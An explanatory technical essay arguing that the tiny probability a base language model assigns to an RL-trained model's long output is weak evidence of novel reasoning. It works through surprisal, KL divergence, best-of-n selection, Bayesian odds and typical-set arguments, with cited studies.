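# Why low whole-sequence likelihood under a base model is weak evidence of novelty

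## Base-model likelihood and the argument from rarity

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Developers first train the network to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Many then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, an automatic check or a second model scores the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring attempts more probable. The base model is the model before RL, even if earlier training had already taught it to follow instructions.

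Researchers disagree about what the later stage adds. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 drew wide press attention because it seemed to develop self-reflection and increasingly long chains of thought during reinforcement learning. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), many authors dispute that reinforcement learning caused these abilities. The base models' training text already contained this kind of reasoning, and the later training may only have exposed or amplified the abilities.

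The probability that the base model gives to an exact output of the RL-trained model is very easy to compute and nearly always extremely small. Training may have produced something new, but the small probability is very weak evidence that it has.

### From token probabilities to the probability of an output

Given a prompt and the text so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The sampler draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text, and the network computes a fresh distribution for the next position. The chain rule of probability turns these separate numbers into the probability of a whole output. For a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ of $T$ tokens,

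$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. *Bridging SFT and RL* (2026) uses the same factorisation for a model's reasoning traces, and it is standard. It involves no approximation and no assumption that tokens are independent, since each factor depends on everything before it. The product is the whole-sequence likelihood, and it belongs to one exact string. A solution with "thus" in place of "so" is a different output with a probability of its own.

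In a toy model, a prompt asks for a remark about the number 7, and every output has exactly three tokens, with two choices at each position. To keep the arithmetic short, the probabilities at each position don't depend on earlier tokens.

| Position | Choices | Base model | RL-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Seven" / "It" | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| 2 | "is" / "looks" | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.8 / 0.2 |
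| 3 | "prime" / "odd" | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.9 / 0.1 |

The base model gives "Seven is prime" a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.1. The RL-trained model gives it 0.36.

### Surprisal, entropy, perplexity and KL divergence

Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers usually take logarithms. The surprisal of an output is the negative logarithm of its probability, and because the logarithm turns a product into a sum, surprisal adds up over tokens:

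$$s(y) = -\ln p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Under the base model, the three tokens of "Seven is prime" contribute 0.69, 0.22 and 1.39 nats, for a total of 2.30 nats.

Entropy is the surprisal that a model's own samples have on average:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{y} p(y \mid x) \ln p(y \mid x).$$

The toy base model's entropy is 0.69 + 0.50 + 0.56, or about 1.76 nats. "Seven is prime" is a little more surprising than the model's average output, while "Seven is odd" is less surprising, with a probability of 0.3 and a surprisal of 1.20. Entropy depends on what counts as an outcome. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found that some RL-trained models became more uncertain on average in their token choices while their final answers became more concentrated.

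Perplexity takes out the length. It is the exponential of the average surprisal per token,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y) = \exp\left(\frac{s(y)}{T}\right),$$

which for "Seven is prime" gives exp(2.30 / 3), or about 2.15. On average the model was as uncertain at each step as if it had been choosing evenly among 2.15 tokens.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two models. Write $q$ for the RL-trained model and $p$ for the base model:

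$$D(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_{y} q(y \mid x) \ln \frac{q(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}.$$

The KL divergence averages the log-likelihood ratio over samples from $q$. In the toy case, the two models differ only at the third token. Nine samples in ten end in "prime" and each contribute ln(0.9 / 0.25) = 1.28 nats. The remaining tenth end in "odd" and each contribute ln(0.1 / 0.75) = −2.01 nats. The average is 0.95 nats. Averaging over the base model's samples instead, with the ratio inverted, gives 1.19 nats, so the direction has to be stated.

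These definitions fit together in a way that matters for everything that follows. The surprisal that the base model assigns, on average, to outputs of the RL-trained model equals the entropy of the RL-trained model plus the KL divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[-\ln p(y \mid x)] = H(q) + D(q \,\|\, p).$$

In the toy case, the surprisal of 2.47 nats consists of 1.52 nats from the variety of the RL-trained model's own outputs and 0.95 nats from its disagreement with the base model. The 1.52 nats, more than half the total, would remain even if the two models agreed perfectly. The likelihood alone does not show how much of the surprisal comes from each source.

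### What reinforcement learning does to the probabilities

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for reasoning as treating each generated solution as a trajectory and raising the probability of trajectories that solve the task. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model writes an output $y$ for a prompt $x$ and a deterministic verifier returns a reward $r$. The reward is 1 if the final answer is exactly correct, or if a program passes its unit tests, and 0 otherwise. Training seeks the parameters that maximise the expected reward. The usual algorithms learn only from the current model's own samples, raising the log-likelihood of correct ones and lowering that of incorrect ones. A common algorithm,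 Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), draws a group of attempts at the same problem and scores each against the group's average. Some versions also subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from a reference model, to limit how far the trained model drifts from it, though Yue and colleagues removed this penalty when they compared algorithms.

This kind of reward gives the same score to two differently worded solutions that reach the same correct answer. Phrasing that happens to appear in correct attempts can therefore become more probable along with the reasoning. Training can greatly change the likelihood of particular strings without changing the underlying approach to a problem.

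### The argument

The inference from rarity has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The RL-trained model wrote the output $y$.
2. The base model gives $y$ a minute probability.
3. So $y$ is something the base model would not have produced.

From there it is a short step to saying that the training taught the model something new.

Both premises are usually true. The trouble is that the conclusion needs a further premise, that a model does not produce outputs to which it gives a minute probability, and this is false for text of any ordinary length, the base model's own text included. Nor does it help to strengthen "would not" to "could not". The network's final step gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero, so every string has some chance of appearing, and Yue and colleagues point out that with an astronomical number of attempts even uniform draws from the vocabulary would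 hit on a correct solution. (Experimenters often cut off the least probable tokens when they sample, and some strings then do become impossible. That is a property of the sampler's settings more than of what the model has learned.)

The conclusion is also ambiguous. "Something the base model would not have produced" may mean this exact string, or it may mean an output of this kind. If $S$ is the set of all outputs of the relevant kind, the base model's probability of producing one of them is a sum:

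$$p(S \mid x) = \sum_{y \in S} p(y \mid x).$$

In the toy model, "Seven is prime" has a probability of 0.1, but the four outputs that mean 7 is prime have a total probability of 0.25. A real solution to a mathematics problem can be phrased in an enormous number of ways, and the total probability of all the phrasings can be many orders of magnitude higher than the probability of one of them. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* gives a sum of the same form for a model that thinks before it answers, in which the probability of an answer is the total over all the lines of thought that might lead to it.

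In this simple form, the argument is an informal inference, and published work on the question mostly measures something other than whole-sequence likelihood. Yue and colleagues use perplexity, and *AMIR-GRPO* (2026) also uses it in a section on whether RL reasoning paths are "truly novel". Wu and colleagues compare which questions each model solves within a given number of attempts.

The closest sound version of this argument is in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, where Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) ask whether training can teach "genuinely new reasoning capabilities". They tie such capabilities to solutions whose probability under the initial model shrinks exponentially with length. In their synthetic task, the model receives $L$ bits and must write $2L$ bits, alternating free choices with parity bits, each of which has exactly one correct value given what precedes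 it. There are $2^L$ valid outputs, so a model that guesses every bit at random succeeds with probability $2^{-L}$, while its probability of writing any particular valid output is $2^{-2L}$. At $L = 16$, the size they used, these probabilities are one in 65,536 and about one in 4.3 billion. A claim of new capability needs the larger figure, the probability of success by any route, and that is the one Amani and colleagues use. A small Llama model learned the task when training revealed part of each solution and gradually withdrew the help. With supervised training followed by ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned only the output format.

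### Three senses of "novel"

A *new string* is an output that the base model has not written and would not write in any realistic number of attempts. Nearly every long output qualifies, so this kind of novelty is of no interest. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) provides an example from search agents. The experiment started from an instruction-tuned model and sampled 64 attempts per question before and after reinforcement learning. Of the sequences of search queries that the RL-trained model wrote, 83.9% appeared in none of the starting model's attempts at the same question. This figure is weak evidence of a large change, because the starting model itself wrote about 40 different sequences in its 64 attempts, and a second batch from it would presumably have contained many unseen ones too. Zhai and colleagues concluded from this and other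 measurements that the training had reweighted existing strategies without meaningfully enlarging the set.

A *rare choice* occurs at a point in the output where the RL-trained model takes a token, and with it perhaps a direction, that the base model would seldom take after the same preceding text. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-4B-Base with its RL-trained counterpart and looked for positions where the two models' most probable next tokens differ. They generated text using the RL-trained model's token at those positions and sampling from the base model everywhere else, and about 4% of the tokens fell at such positions. This suggests how local the changes can be, but the RL-trained model's most probable token may not have been rare under the base model. In the toy model, the most probable third token changes from "odd" to "prime", yet the base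 model already chose "prime" a quarter of the time. Isolated rare tokens are also weak evidence, because any model that samples will sometimes draw an improbable one. A choice would count if the RL-trained model made it regularly and the base model hardly ever made it in the same place.

When most people ask whether reinforcement learning creates anything, they have in mind a *new strategy*. A strategy is a class of outputs that take the same approach to a task, whatever their wording, so grouping outputs by strategy requires deciding which differences matter. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups solutions into "reasoning routes" by how they represent the problem and by their key mechanism, ignoring notation, arithmetic and the final answer. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) instead converts each sentence into a numerical representation of its meaning and counts an RL-generated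 sentence as rare when it lies far from its five nearest neighbours among the base model's sentences. This measure is closer to the idea of a strategy than likelihood is, but it would also count an unusual remark inside a familiar solution as rare.

None of the three guarantees the next. An ordinary solution can open with a rare word, and a successful approach can be rare even when no single choice in it is. Amani and colleagues give the simplest case, a task of $n$ steps, each of which the model gets right with probability $p$, so that it completes the whole task with probability $p^n$. With twenty steps and $p = 1/2$, that is about one in a million.

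In *Amortized Reasoning Tree Search*, a study of what reinforcement learning suppresses, Hong, Yu and Pan (2026) treat unlikely strings as unlikely strategies. They sampled 64 responses to each problem from the base model, Qwen-2.5-7B, and selected the two correct responses with the lowest likelihood, which they describe as "long-tail" reasoning strategies. They did not select by approach, so the two least likely responses may solve the problem in the same way as the two most likely ones, in odder words. If the ranking uses total likelihood, as its description suggests, greater length alone would also push a response towards the bottom. Over 300 steps of GRPO, the probability of these responses fell to roughly 0.3 of its starting value, while that of the most likely correct responses rose by a factor of about 1.6. This is evidence that those particular strings became less probable, but the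 strategies behind them may not have, since other phrasings of the same approach may have gained what these lost.

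## Why every long output is improbable

Suppose that the base model's own answers to a prompt have an average surprisal of 0.4 nats per token. Surprisal adds up over tokens, so an ordinary answer of 2,000 tokens has a surprisal of about 800 nats and a probability of

$$e^{-800} \approx 10^{-347}.$$

Even an answer that the base model wrote itself is improbable if it is long. At an average of 0.4 nats per token, an answer of about 390 tokens, or a few paragraphs, has a probability of about $10^{-68}$, which is also the probability that a well-shuffled deck of cards ends up in one particular order. At 8,000 tokens, the surprisal is 3,200 nats and the probability is about $10^{-1390}$.

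The rate of 0.4 nats is realistic. Wu and colleagues used a base model to score reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4 on problems that the base model had solved and its RL-trained version had not. The perplexities ranged from 1.17 to 1.70, or 0.16 to 0.53 nats per token. A model's own text can be more predictable. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) reports an average token entropy of 0.118 nats for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a set of competition problems. At that rate, a 2,000-token answer has a surprisal of 236 nats and a probability below $10^{-102}$, so long outputs are improbable even at the lower rate.

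Some long outputs are probable. A base model can predict the numbers from 1 to 1,000 almost perfectly, and at 0.001 nats per token, even 2,000 tokens have a probability of about 14%. But ordinary reasoning leaves some choice of wording at many points, and a little uncertainty at each is enough to make the whole sequence improbable. Even an output that the model produces every time under greedy decoding can have a very low probability. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, but if each of those tokens has a probability of 0.9, 2,000 of them have a joint probability below $10^{-91}$.

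### Longer answers are less probable

Every factor in the product is at most 1, so adding a token can never raise the probability of the text. Suppose an RL-trained model solves a problem exactly as the base model does, then uses 500 tokens to check the result. Much of the check repeats the solution, so it is fairly predictable under the base model, at perhaps 0.2 nats per token. The check still adds 100 nats, which makes the output less probable by a factor of about $10^{43}$. If answers grow from 2,000 to 8,000 tokens at the original 0.4 nats per token, their probability falls by a factor of about $10^{1042}$.

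Reinforcement learning often changes the length of answers, and better reasoning is only one possible cause. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) distinguishes the effect of the reward, which may favour long or short answers, from a length bias built into the loss function, the quantity that training minimises. GRPO has this built-in bias because it divides each answer's advantage, its score relative to the group, evenly among the answer's tokens. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 is penalised 0.002 per token if it has 500 tokens, but only 0.0005 if it has 2,000. According to *RL in Name Only?* (2025), this encourages long incorrect answers. In its experiments, a simpler training method also produced longer outputs when it learned from both correct and incorrect answers than from correct ones alone. Researchers often interpret such growth as a sign that the model is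 learning to reason.

Training can also shorten responses. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* reports that responses from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that accepts images and text, became much shorter when it trained on one dataset but grew when the training data also included a set of mathematics problems. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports both outcomes in a single project: ordinary GRPO reduced responses almost to nothing, while a different reward without a length penalty made them grow uncontrollably, with no matching gain in correctness. If surprisal per token stayed constant, the base model would assign far higher probability to the short responses than to its own outputs, and far lower probability to the long ones, but neither difference would show that the trained model had discovered anything.

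*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* holds that longer responses let a model explore more patterns of reasoning and develop better strategies, so extra length isn't always padding. But the likelihood of the whole sequence falls whether the extra tokens contain a new idea or check the same sum again.

### Rarity as evidence

Bayes' theorem gives a way to measure how weak the evidence is. Let $N$ be the hypothesis that a 2,000-token output uses a strategy that the base model hardly ever uses, and let $E$ be the observation that the base model gives the output a probability below $10^{-100}$. In terms of odds,

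$$\frac{P(N \mid E)}{P(\text{not } N \mid E)} = \frac{P(N)}{P(\text{not } N)} \times \frac{P(E \mid N)}{P(E \mid \text{not } N)}.$$

The last fraction is the Bayes factor, the number by which the observation multiplies the odds. $E$ is almost certain whether the output is novel or ordinary, because nearly all ordinary outputs of that length are just as improbable. If $E$ has probability 0.999 for a novel output and 0.99 for an ordinary one, the Bayes factor is 1.009, which raises a 20% probability of novelty to 20.1%.

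The same reasoning gives a different result for short outputs, which may be why the argument from rarity seems natural. Suppose the RL-trained model answers a question with a single token that has a probability below one in a billion under the base model. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens has at most 150,000 such tokens, so their total probability is at most 0.00015. The base model would choose one of them less than once in 6,600 attempts, so $E$ would be improbable for an ordinary output and the Bayes factor could be large. For longer outputs, there are so many possible strings that individually negligible probabilities add up to nearly 1.

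Philosophers know the general mistake from other debates. Elliott Sober, in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning*, discusses the argument that if a theory makes an event very improbable and the event happens, the theory is probably false. It resembles a valid form of deductive argument, modus tollens: if X then Y, not Y, therefore not X. Sober shows that the probabilistic version fails. An American roulette wheel lands on double zero with probability 1/38, so in 3,800 spins one expects 100 double zeros. Suppose that exactly 100 occur. The theory of the wheel has done as well as it could, yet the probability that it gives to the exact sequence is

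$$\left(\tfrac{1}{38}\right)^{100}\left(\tfrac{37}{38}\right)^{3700} \approx 10^{-201}.$$

This is a surprisal of about 0.12 nats per spin, close to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's entropy per token. A theory that predicts each of many events well usually gives the whole series a tiny probability.

Sober also rejects the weaker claim that an improbable event counts at least a little against a theory, using an example from the statistician Richard Royall. A valet brings one of two urns. In the first, 2% of the balls are white, and in the second, only 0.0001% are. A ball drawn from the urn he brought is white. That was improbable under the hypothesis that he brought the first urn, yet it favours that hypothesis over the alternative by a factor of 20,000. Sober concludes that evidence is comparative, meaning that an observation favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first, regardless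 of the absolute size of the two probabilities.

The argument from rarity relies on one tiny probability, without considering how probable the output would be under any other hypothesis. The remedy is to compare the output's surprisal with the range expected for the base model's own outputs, or the probabilities that the two models assign to the output.

### Improbable events and surprising ones

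The mathematician Warren Weaver separated improbability from surprise in an article of 1948, "Probability, Rarity, Interest, and Surprise". He proposed a surprise index, which Cook (2024), in *A surprising result about surprise index*, explains. If the possible outcomes have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$, the index of outcome $i$ is

$$S_i = \frac{\sum_j p_j^2}{p_i}.$$

The numerator is the average probability of the outcome that occurs, because each outcome's probability $p_j$ is weighted by its chance of occurring, which is also $p_j$. The index therefore measures how much less probable an outcome is than average. With $N$ equally probable outcomes, it is exactly 1, however large $N$ is. For example, every order of a shuffled deck is extremely improbable, but none is surprising. Cook's contrasting example is the number of legs of a randomly chosen person. Nearly everyone has two, so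 the numerator is close to 1 and any other number has a large index.

In the toy model of remarks about the number 7, the squared probabilities under the base model add up to 0.2125. An output's index is this sum divided by the output's probability. "Seven is odd", with a probability of 0.3, has an index of 0.71, and "Seven is prime", with a probability of 0.1, has an index of 2.1. Even the least probable outputs, such as "Seven looks prime", have an index of 8.5, which is not large.

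Weaver's distinction applies directly to language models, but his index doesn't work for long outputs. Take a model that chooses at each position between two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Its entropy is 0.325 nats per token, so an ordinary sample of 2,000 tokens has a probability of about $e^{-650}$. The sum of squared probabilities is 0.82 per position, or about $e^{-397}$ for the whole sequence. Dividing this by the sample's probability gives an index of around $10^{110}$, even though the sample is ordinary. The index is so large because outputs that consist almost entirely of the more probable token dominate the sum of squares, although the model hardly ever writes them. This problem doesn't arise in the uniform case, where all outcomes have the same probability.

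Later writers have proposed other accounts of what makes an improbable event surprising. *What Makes Something Surprising?*, by Baras and Na'aman, lists several. Paul Horwich suggested that a surprising event casts doubt on one's beliefs about the circumstances. For George Schlesinger, the event must be improbable as a kind of event as well as individually. Maguire, Moser and colleagues, in *Seeing Patterns in Randomness*, argue that surprising observations undermine an existing model and point to a different cause. Baras and Na'aman think that an event must also matter to the person. Their account might explain why a correct solution to a famous problem seems more remarkable than equally improbable nonsense, but that explanation concerns what matters to readers. Schlesinger's condition is the most useful for judging what training has added because it concerns the probability of the kind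 of output, and a new strategy is a kind of output that the base model rarely produces.

### How much of the surprisal comes from the change

Most of an output's improbability cancels when we take the ratio of its probabilities under the two models. If the base model gives an output a probability of $10^{-347}$ and the RL-trained model gives it $10^{-345}$, the output is 100 times as likely under the RL-trained model, which is evidence that the RL-trained model produced it.

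The same step proves the earlier identity, which splits the expected surprisal into an entropy and a KL divergence. For any output $y$, adding and subtracting the RL-trained model's log-probability gives

$$-\ln p(y \mid x) = -\ln q(y \mid x) + \ln \frac{q(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}.$$

When we average both sides over the RL-trained model's outputs, the left side becomes the cross-entropy, which is the expected surprisal under the base model. The two terms on the right become the entropy $H(q)$ and the KL divergence $D(q \,\|\, p)$.

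Only the KL divergence measures how much RL training changed the model. To estimate it, a researcher samples outputs from the RL-trained model, computes each output's log-probability under both that model and the base model, and averages the differences.

Training can change the entropy too, which makes raw surprisal harder to interpret. In *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, training with GSPO, a relative of GRPO, reduced the average token entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the AIME 2025 competition problems from 0.134 to 0.065 nats. If answers had 2,000 tokens before and after, the entropy of a whole answer would fall from about 268 nats to 130. As long as the KL divergence was below 138 nats, the RL-trained model's outputs would then be, on average, more probable under the base model than the base model's own outputs, even though the model had changed. In contrast, Wu and colleagues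 found that some RL-trained models make more uncertain token choices, which raises the entropy, and with it the surprisal, even if the KL divergence is small.

Multiplying average token entropy by answer length only roughly estimates the entropy of whole answers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) warns that the average differs from the sum over a response, and that neither measures whether the likely responses are correct.

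### The cost of choosing the best of many attempts

Best-of-$n$ selection helps show how large a KL divergence of a few nats is. The procedure samples $n$ outputs from the base model for the same prompt and keeps the one that a reward function scores highest. It therefore cannot introduce anything the base model would not write in $n$ attempts, but it can still improve performance greatly. If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and the reward function scores correct solutions above incorrect ones, the best of 1,000 attempts is correct 63% of the time.

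The cost of this improvement follows from a short calculation. Rank the base model's outputs by reward, and let $u$ be the share of its probability that lies on outputs with a lower reward. A single attempt is equally likely to have any $u$ between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ attempts has a $u$ with density $nu^{n-1}$, so selection multiplies the probability of an output at $u$ by about $nu^{n-1}$. At the top of the ranking, this factor is $n$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the factor over the selected outputs, and since the average of $\ln u$ over them is $-1/n$,

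$$D(\text{best-of-}n \,\|\, p) \approx \ln n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For $n = 1{,}000$, this is 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats. A 2,000-token answer has a raw surprisal of 800 nats, so the effect of picking the best of a thousand attempts is less than 1% of that.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many researchers had treated as exact, is an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two possible outputs, each with probability 1/2. As $n$ grows, best-of-$n$ almost always chooses the better one and the formula grows without limit, but the true divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. They also showed that the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the base model's most probable output. If no output has a probability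 above $10^{-20}$, the error for $n = 1{,}000$ is negligible. The formula is thus most accurate when every output is extremely improbable. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) obtains the same bound by another route.

From the 5.9-nat figure, we can see that a large improvement in performance can account for only a very small part of the raw surprisal. Reinforcement learning doesn't have to behave like best-of-$n$ selection, however, and a divergence above 5.9 nats doesn't prove that a model has learned something a thousand attempts would not reveal.

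### High reward and low base likelihood

Low likelihood can also come with high reward as a matter of arithmetic. Consider training that maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the base model, where a larger $\beta$ means a stronger penalty for drifting. This problem has an exact solution:

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward and the constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

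$$\ln p(y \mid x) = \ln q(y \mid x) - \frac{r(y)}{\beta} + \ln Z.$$

If the trained model gives two outputs the same probability, the one with the higher reward must have had the lower probability under the base model. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward difference of 0.5 means its base probability was lower by 5 nats, or a factor of about 150. Both outputs were already possible under the base model, and training changed their relative probability.

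RLVR's reward is pass-or-fail, so all correct outputs get the same reward. Training therefore multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. Suppose that the base model succeeds 1% of the time and $\beta = 0.1$. The ideal trained model then succeeds 99.5% of the time, and each correct output becomes about 100 times as probable. If a correct solution has a surprisal of 800 nats under the base model, its surprisal under the trained model is 795.4 nats. That exact solution is still extremely improbable, even though the trained model almost always succeeds.

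*A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (Tan, Valvoda and colleagues, 2024) extends the equation to large collections of outputs. Over many samples, the average of $\ln q$ settles near a constant, the negative of the model's entropy. The average base log-probability and the average reward divided by $\beta$ must then also have a nearly constant sum, so when one rises, the other falls. Tan and colleagues tested this on a version of Llama 2 7B trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. The reward came from a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. They generated answers to 1,000 prompts under 25 combinations of sampling method and temperature, a setting that controls how often the sampler picks less probable tokens. Across collections of answers, the correlation between average base log-probability and average reward was −0.93.

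Tan and colleagues resampled 50,000 collections from the 25 sets, so the correlation in effect compares only 25 settings. But higher temperatures gave lower average base likelihood and higher average reward, even though only the sampler's settings changed and the model's weights stayed the same.

Individual answers showed the opposite relationship from groups of answers, an example of Simpson's paradox. Answers with a higher base likelihood tended to have a higher reward, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Tan and colleagues suggest that the base model had probably seen similar helpful text in its training data. A low likelihood therefore doesn't indicate that a particular answer is good, even when groups of less likely answers earn more reward.

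The equation describes an ideal result, and real training may not reach it or may omit the KL penalty. One can always define a reward that makes the equation true of a given trained model, as Tan and colleagues note, but it may not be the reward the developers used.

### KL divergence also grows with length

Replacing raw surprisal with the KL divergence removes the part that comes from the RL-trained model's own variety. It doesn't remove the effect of length. The chain rule that splits the probability of an output into token probabilities also splits the divergence. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) proves that the divergence between two models over whole sequences is a sum over positions:

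$$D(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim q}\Big[D\big(q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

Each term is the divergence between the models' next-token distributions, averaged over the texts the RL-trained model might have written up to that point, and cannot be negative. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) gives the same sum for outputs of varying length. If the models differ by an average of 0.02 nats per token, the total divergence is 40 nats for 2,000-token answers and 160 nats for 8,000-token answers. A model that learns to write longer answers will therefore seem to have moved further from its base model even if the average divergence per token has not increased.

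Small differences in wording can also add up to a large divergence. Suppose that the base model introduces a conclusion with "so" 80% of the time and "thus" 20% of the time, and that training reverses these preferences. Each such choice contributes

$$0.8 \ln \frac{0.8}{0.2} + 0.2 \ln \frac{0.2}{0.8} \approx 0.83 \text{ nats}.$$

An answer with 50 such choices has a divergence of about 42 nats, roughly seven times that of picking the best of a thousand attempts, even though every step of the reasoning is the same. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) uses the chain rule for a different split, dividing the divergence exactly into a part for what the model chooses to do and a part for how it words that choice.

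## Typicality: comparison with the base model's own outputs

The surprisal of an output becomes informative when compared with the surprisal of outputs that the base model writes for the same prompt. This works because long outputs from a single source tend to have nearly the same surprisal per token, a regularity called the asymptotic equipartition property. The regularity becomes exact only as the length grows without limit.

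### Coin flips

If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, heads has a surprisal of 0.288 nats and tails 1.386 nats, so the entropy is 0.75 × 0.288 + 0.25 × 1.386, or 0.562 nats per flip. A run of 2,000 flips contains about 1,500 heads and 500 tails, so its total surprisal is about 1,125 nats.

The total surprisal varies little from run to run. The surprisal of one flip has a standard deviation of 0.476 nats. The variances of independent flips add up, so the standard deviation of the total is 0.476 × √2000, or about 21 nats. Roughly 95% of runs have a total between 1,082 and 1,167 nats. The standard deviation of the average surprisal per flip is only about 0.011 nats, and it shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ as the number of flips $T$ grows, which is the law of large numbers applied to surprisal.

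The sequences in that range are the typical ones. They make up fewer than one in $10^{90}$ of all possible sequences of 2,000 flips, yet the coin produces one of them 95% of the time.

### The same result for language models

The tokens of a text are not independent, and the distribution they come from changes at every position, so the argument for coins doesn't carry over directly. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2025), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, proved a version that needs neither independence nor a fixed distribution. It compares two averages along the same text. One is the log-perplexity, $\ell(y) = s(y)/T$, which is the surprisal per token. The other is the empirical entropy. At each position, one takes the entropy of the model's whole next-token distribution, whichever token the sampler then drew, and averages over positions:

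$$h(y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H\big(p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

For text the model itself generates, the probability that $\ell$ and $h$ differ by more than any fixed amount $\epsilon$ goes to zero as the text gets longer.

The proof uses the entropy at each position, which is the average surprisal of the next token given everything before it. The surprisal of the token that came up minus this entropy averages zero, whatever the earlier text was. The differences at separate positions are therefore uncorrelated, even if the tokens depend heavily on each other, so the variance of the sum of the differences is the sum of their variances. If no token can have a surprisal above $G$, the variance of $\ell - h$ is at most $G^2/T$, which goes to zero as $T$ grows.

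The bound $G$ exists if every token that the model can produce has a probability above some floor. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai mention $10^{-10}$ as an example, which makes $G$ about 23 nats. At 2,000 tokens, the proof then guarantees only that the standard deviation of $\ell - h$ is below about 0.5 nats per token, which is more than the entire surprisal per token of an ordinary output. A useful test needs the actual spread. They define the log-deviation of a next-token distribution as the standard deviation of its surprisal,

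$$\lambda(p) = \sqrt{\sum_{v} p(v)\,(\ln p(v))^2 - H(p)^2},$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary, and the log-deviation of a text as

$$\lambda(y) = \frac{1}{T}\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lambda^2\big(p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)}.$$

The typical set contains the texts of a given length for which $|\ell(y) - h(y)| < \epsilon$. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often any random quantity can stray far from its mean, then gives

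$$\Pr\big(|\ell(y) - h(y)| > \alpha\,\lambda(y)\big) \le \frac{1}{\alpha^2}.$$

At most a quarter of the model's samples should be more than two log-deviations out, and at most a ninth more than three. The derivation is informal because it holds fixed the next-token distributions along one text and treats the tokens as independent draws from them, although $\lambda(y)$ varies from text to text.

*A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) proves the stronger result that the probability of a deviation of a given size falls exponentially with length. It also shows that when text comes from another source, its surprisal per token under the scoring model settles near the cross-entropy. For an RL-trained model scored by its base model, the cross-entropy is the RL-trained model's entropy plus its KL divergence from the base model. If training lowers the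 entropy by about as much as it adds in divergence, the outputs will look typical of the base model even though the model has changed.

### A typical range for 2,000 tokens

Suppose that the surprisal of each token in the base model's outputs has a mean of 0.4 nats and a standard deviation of 1 nat. (The standard deviation can exceed the mean because most tokens are nearly certain and a few are very surprising.) If we treat the tokens as independent, the total surprisal of a 2,000-token output has a mean of 800 nats and a standard deviation of √2000, or about 45 nats. An ordinary output of that length therefore has a probability of about $10^{-347}$, while one with a surprisal of 1,000 nats has a probability of about $10^{-434}$. Both probabilities are negligible, but only the second output is unusual for this model, because its surprisal is about 4.5 standard deviations above the mean.

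How unusual such a total is depends on the shape of the distribution. Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that at most 5% of outputs lie that far from the mean. If the totals follow a normal distribution, the share is about one in 130,000. Sums of many small contributions are usually close to normal, although occasional very surprising tokens make large totals somewhat more common than they would be under a normal distribution.

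Unusual surprisal can carry real weight as evidence, which low probability alone could not, because few ordinary outputs reach 1,000 nats.

The independence assumption leaves out a second source of variation, the difference in empirical entropy $h$ between outputs. One solution may consist mostly of routine algebra and another of loosely worded explanation. If $h$ has a standard deviation of just 0.05 nats per token across the base model's outputs, that adds a standard deviation of 100 nats at 2,000 tokens. If the two sources are unrelated, combining this with the original 45 nats gives a standard deviation of about 110 nats, so the output at 1,000 nats is only 1.8 standard deviations from the mean.

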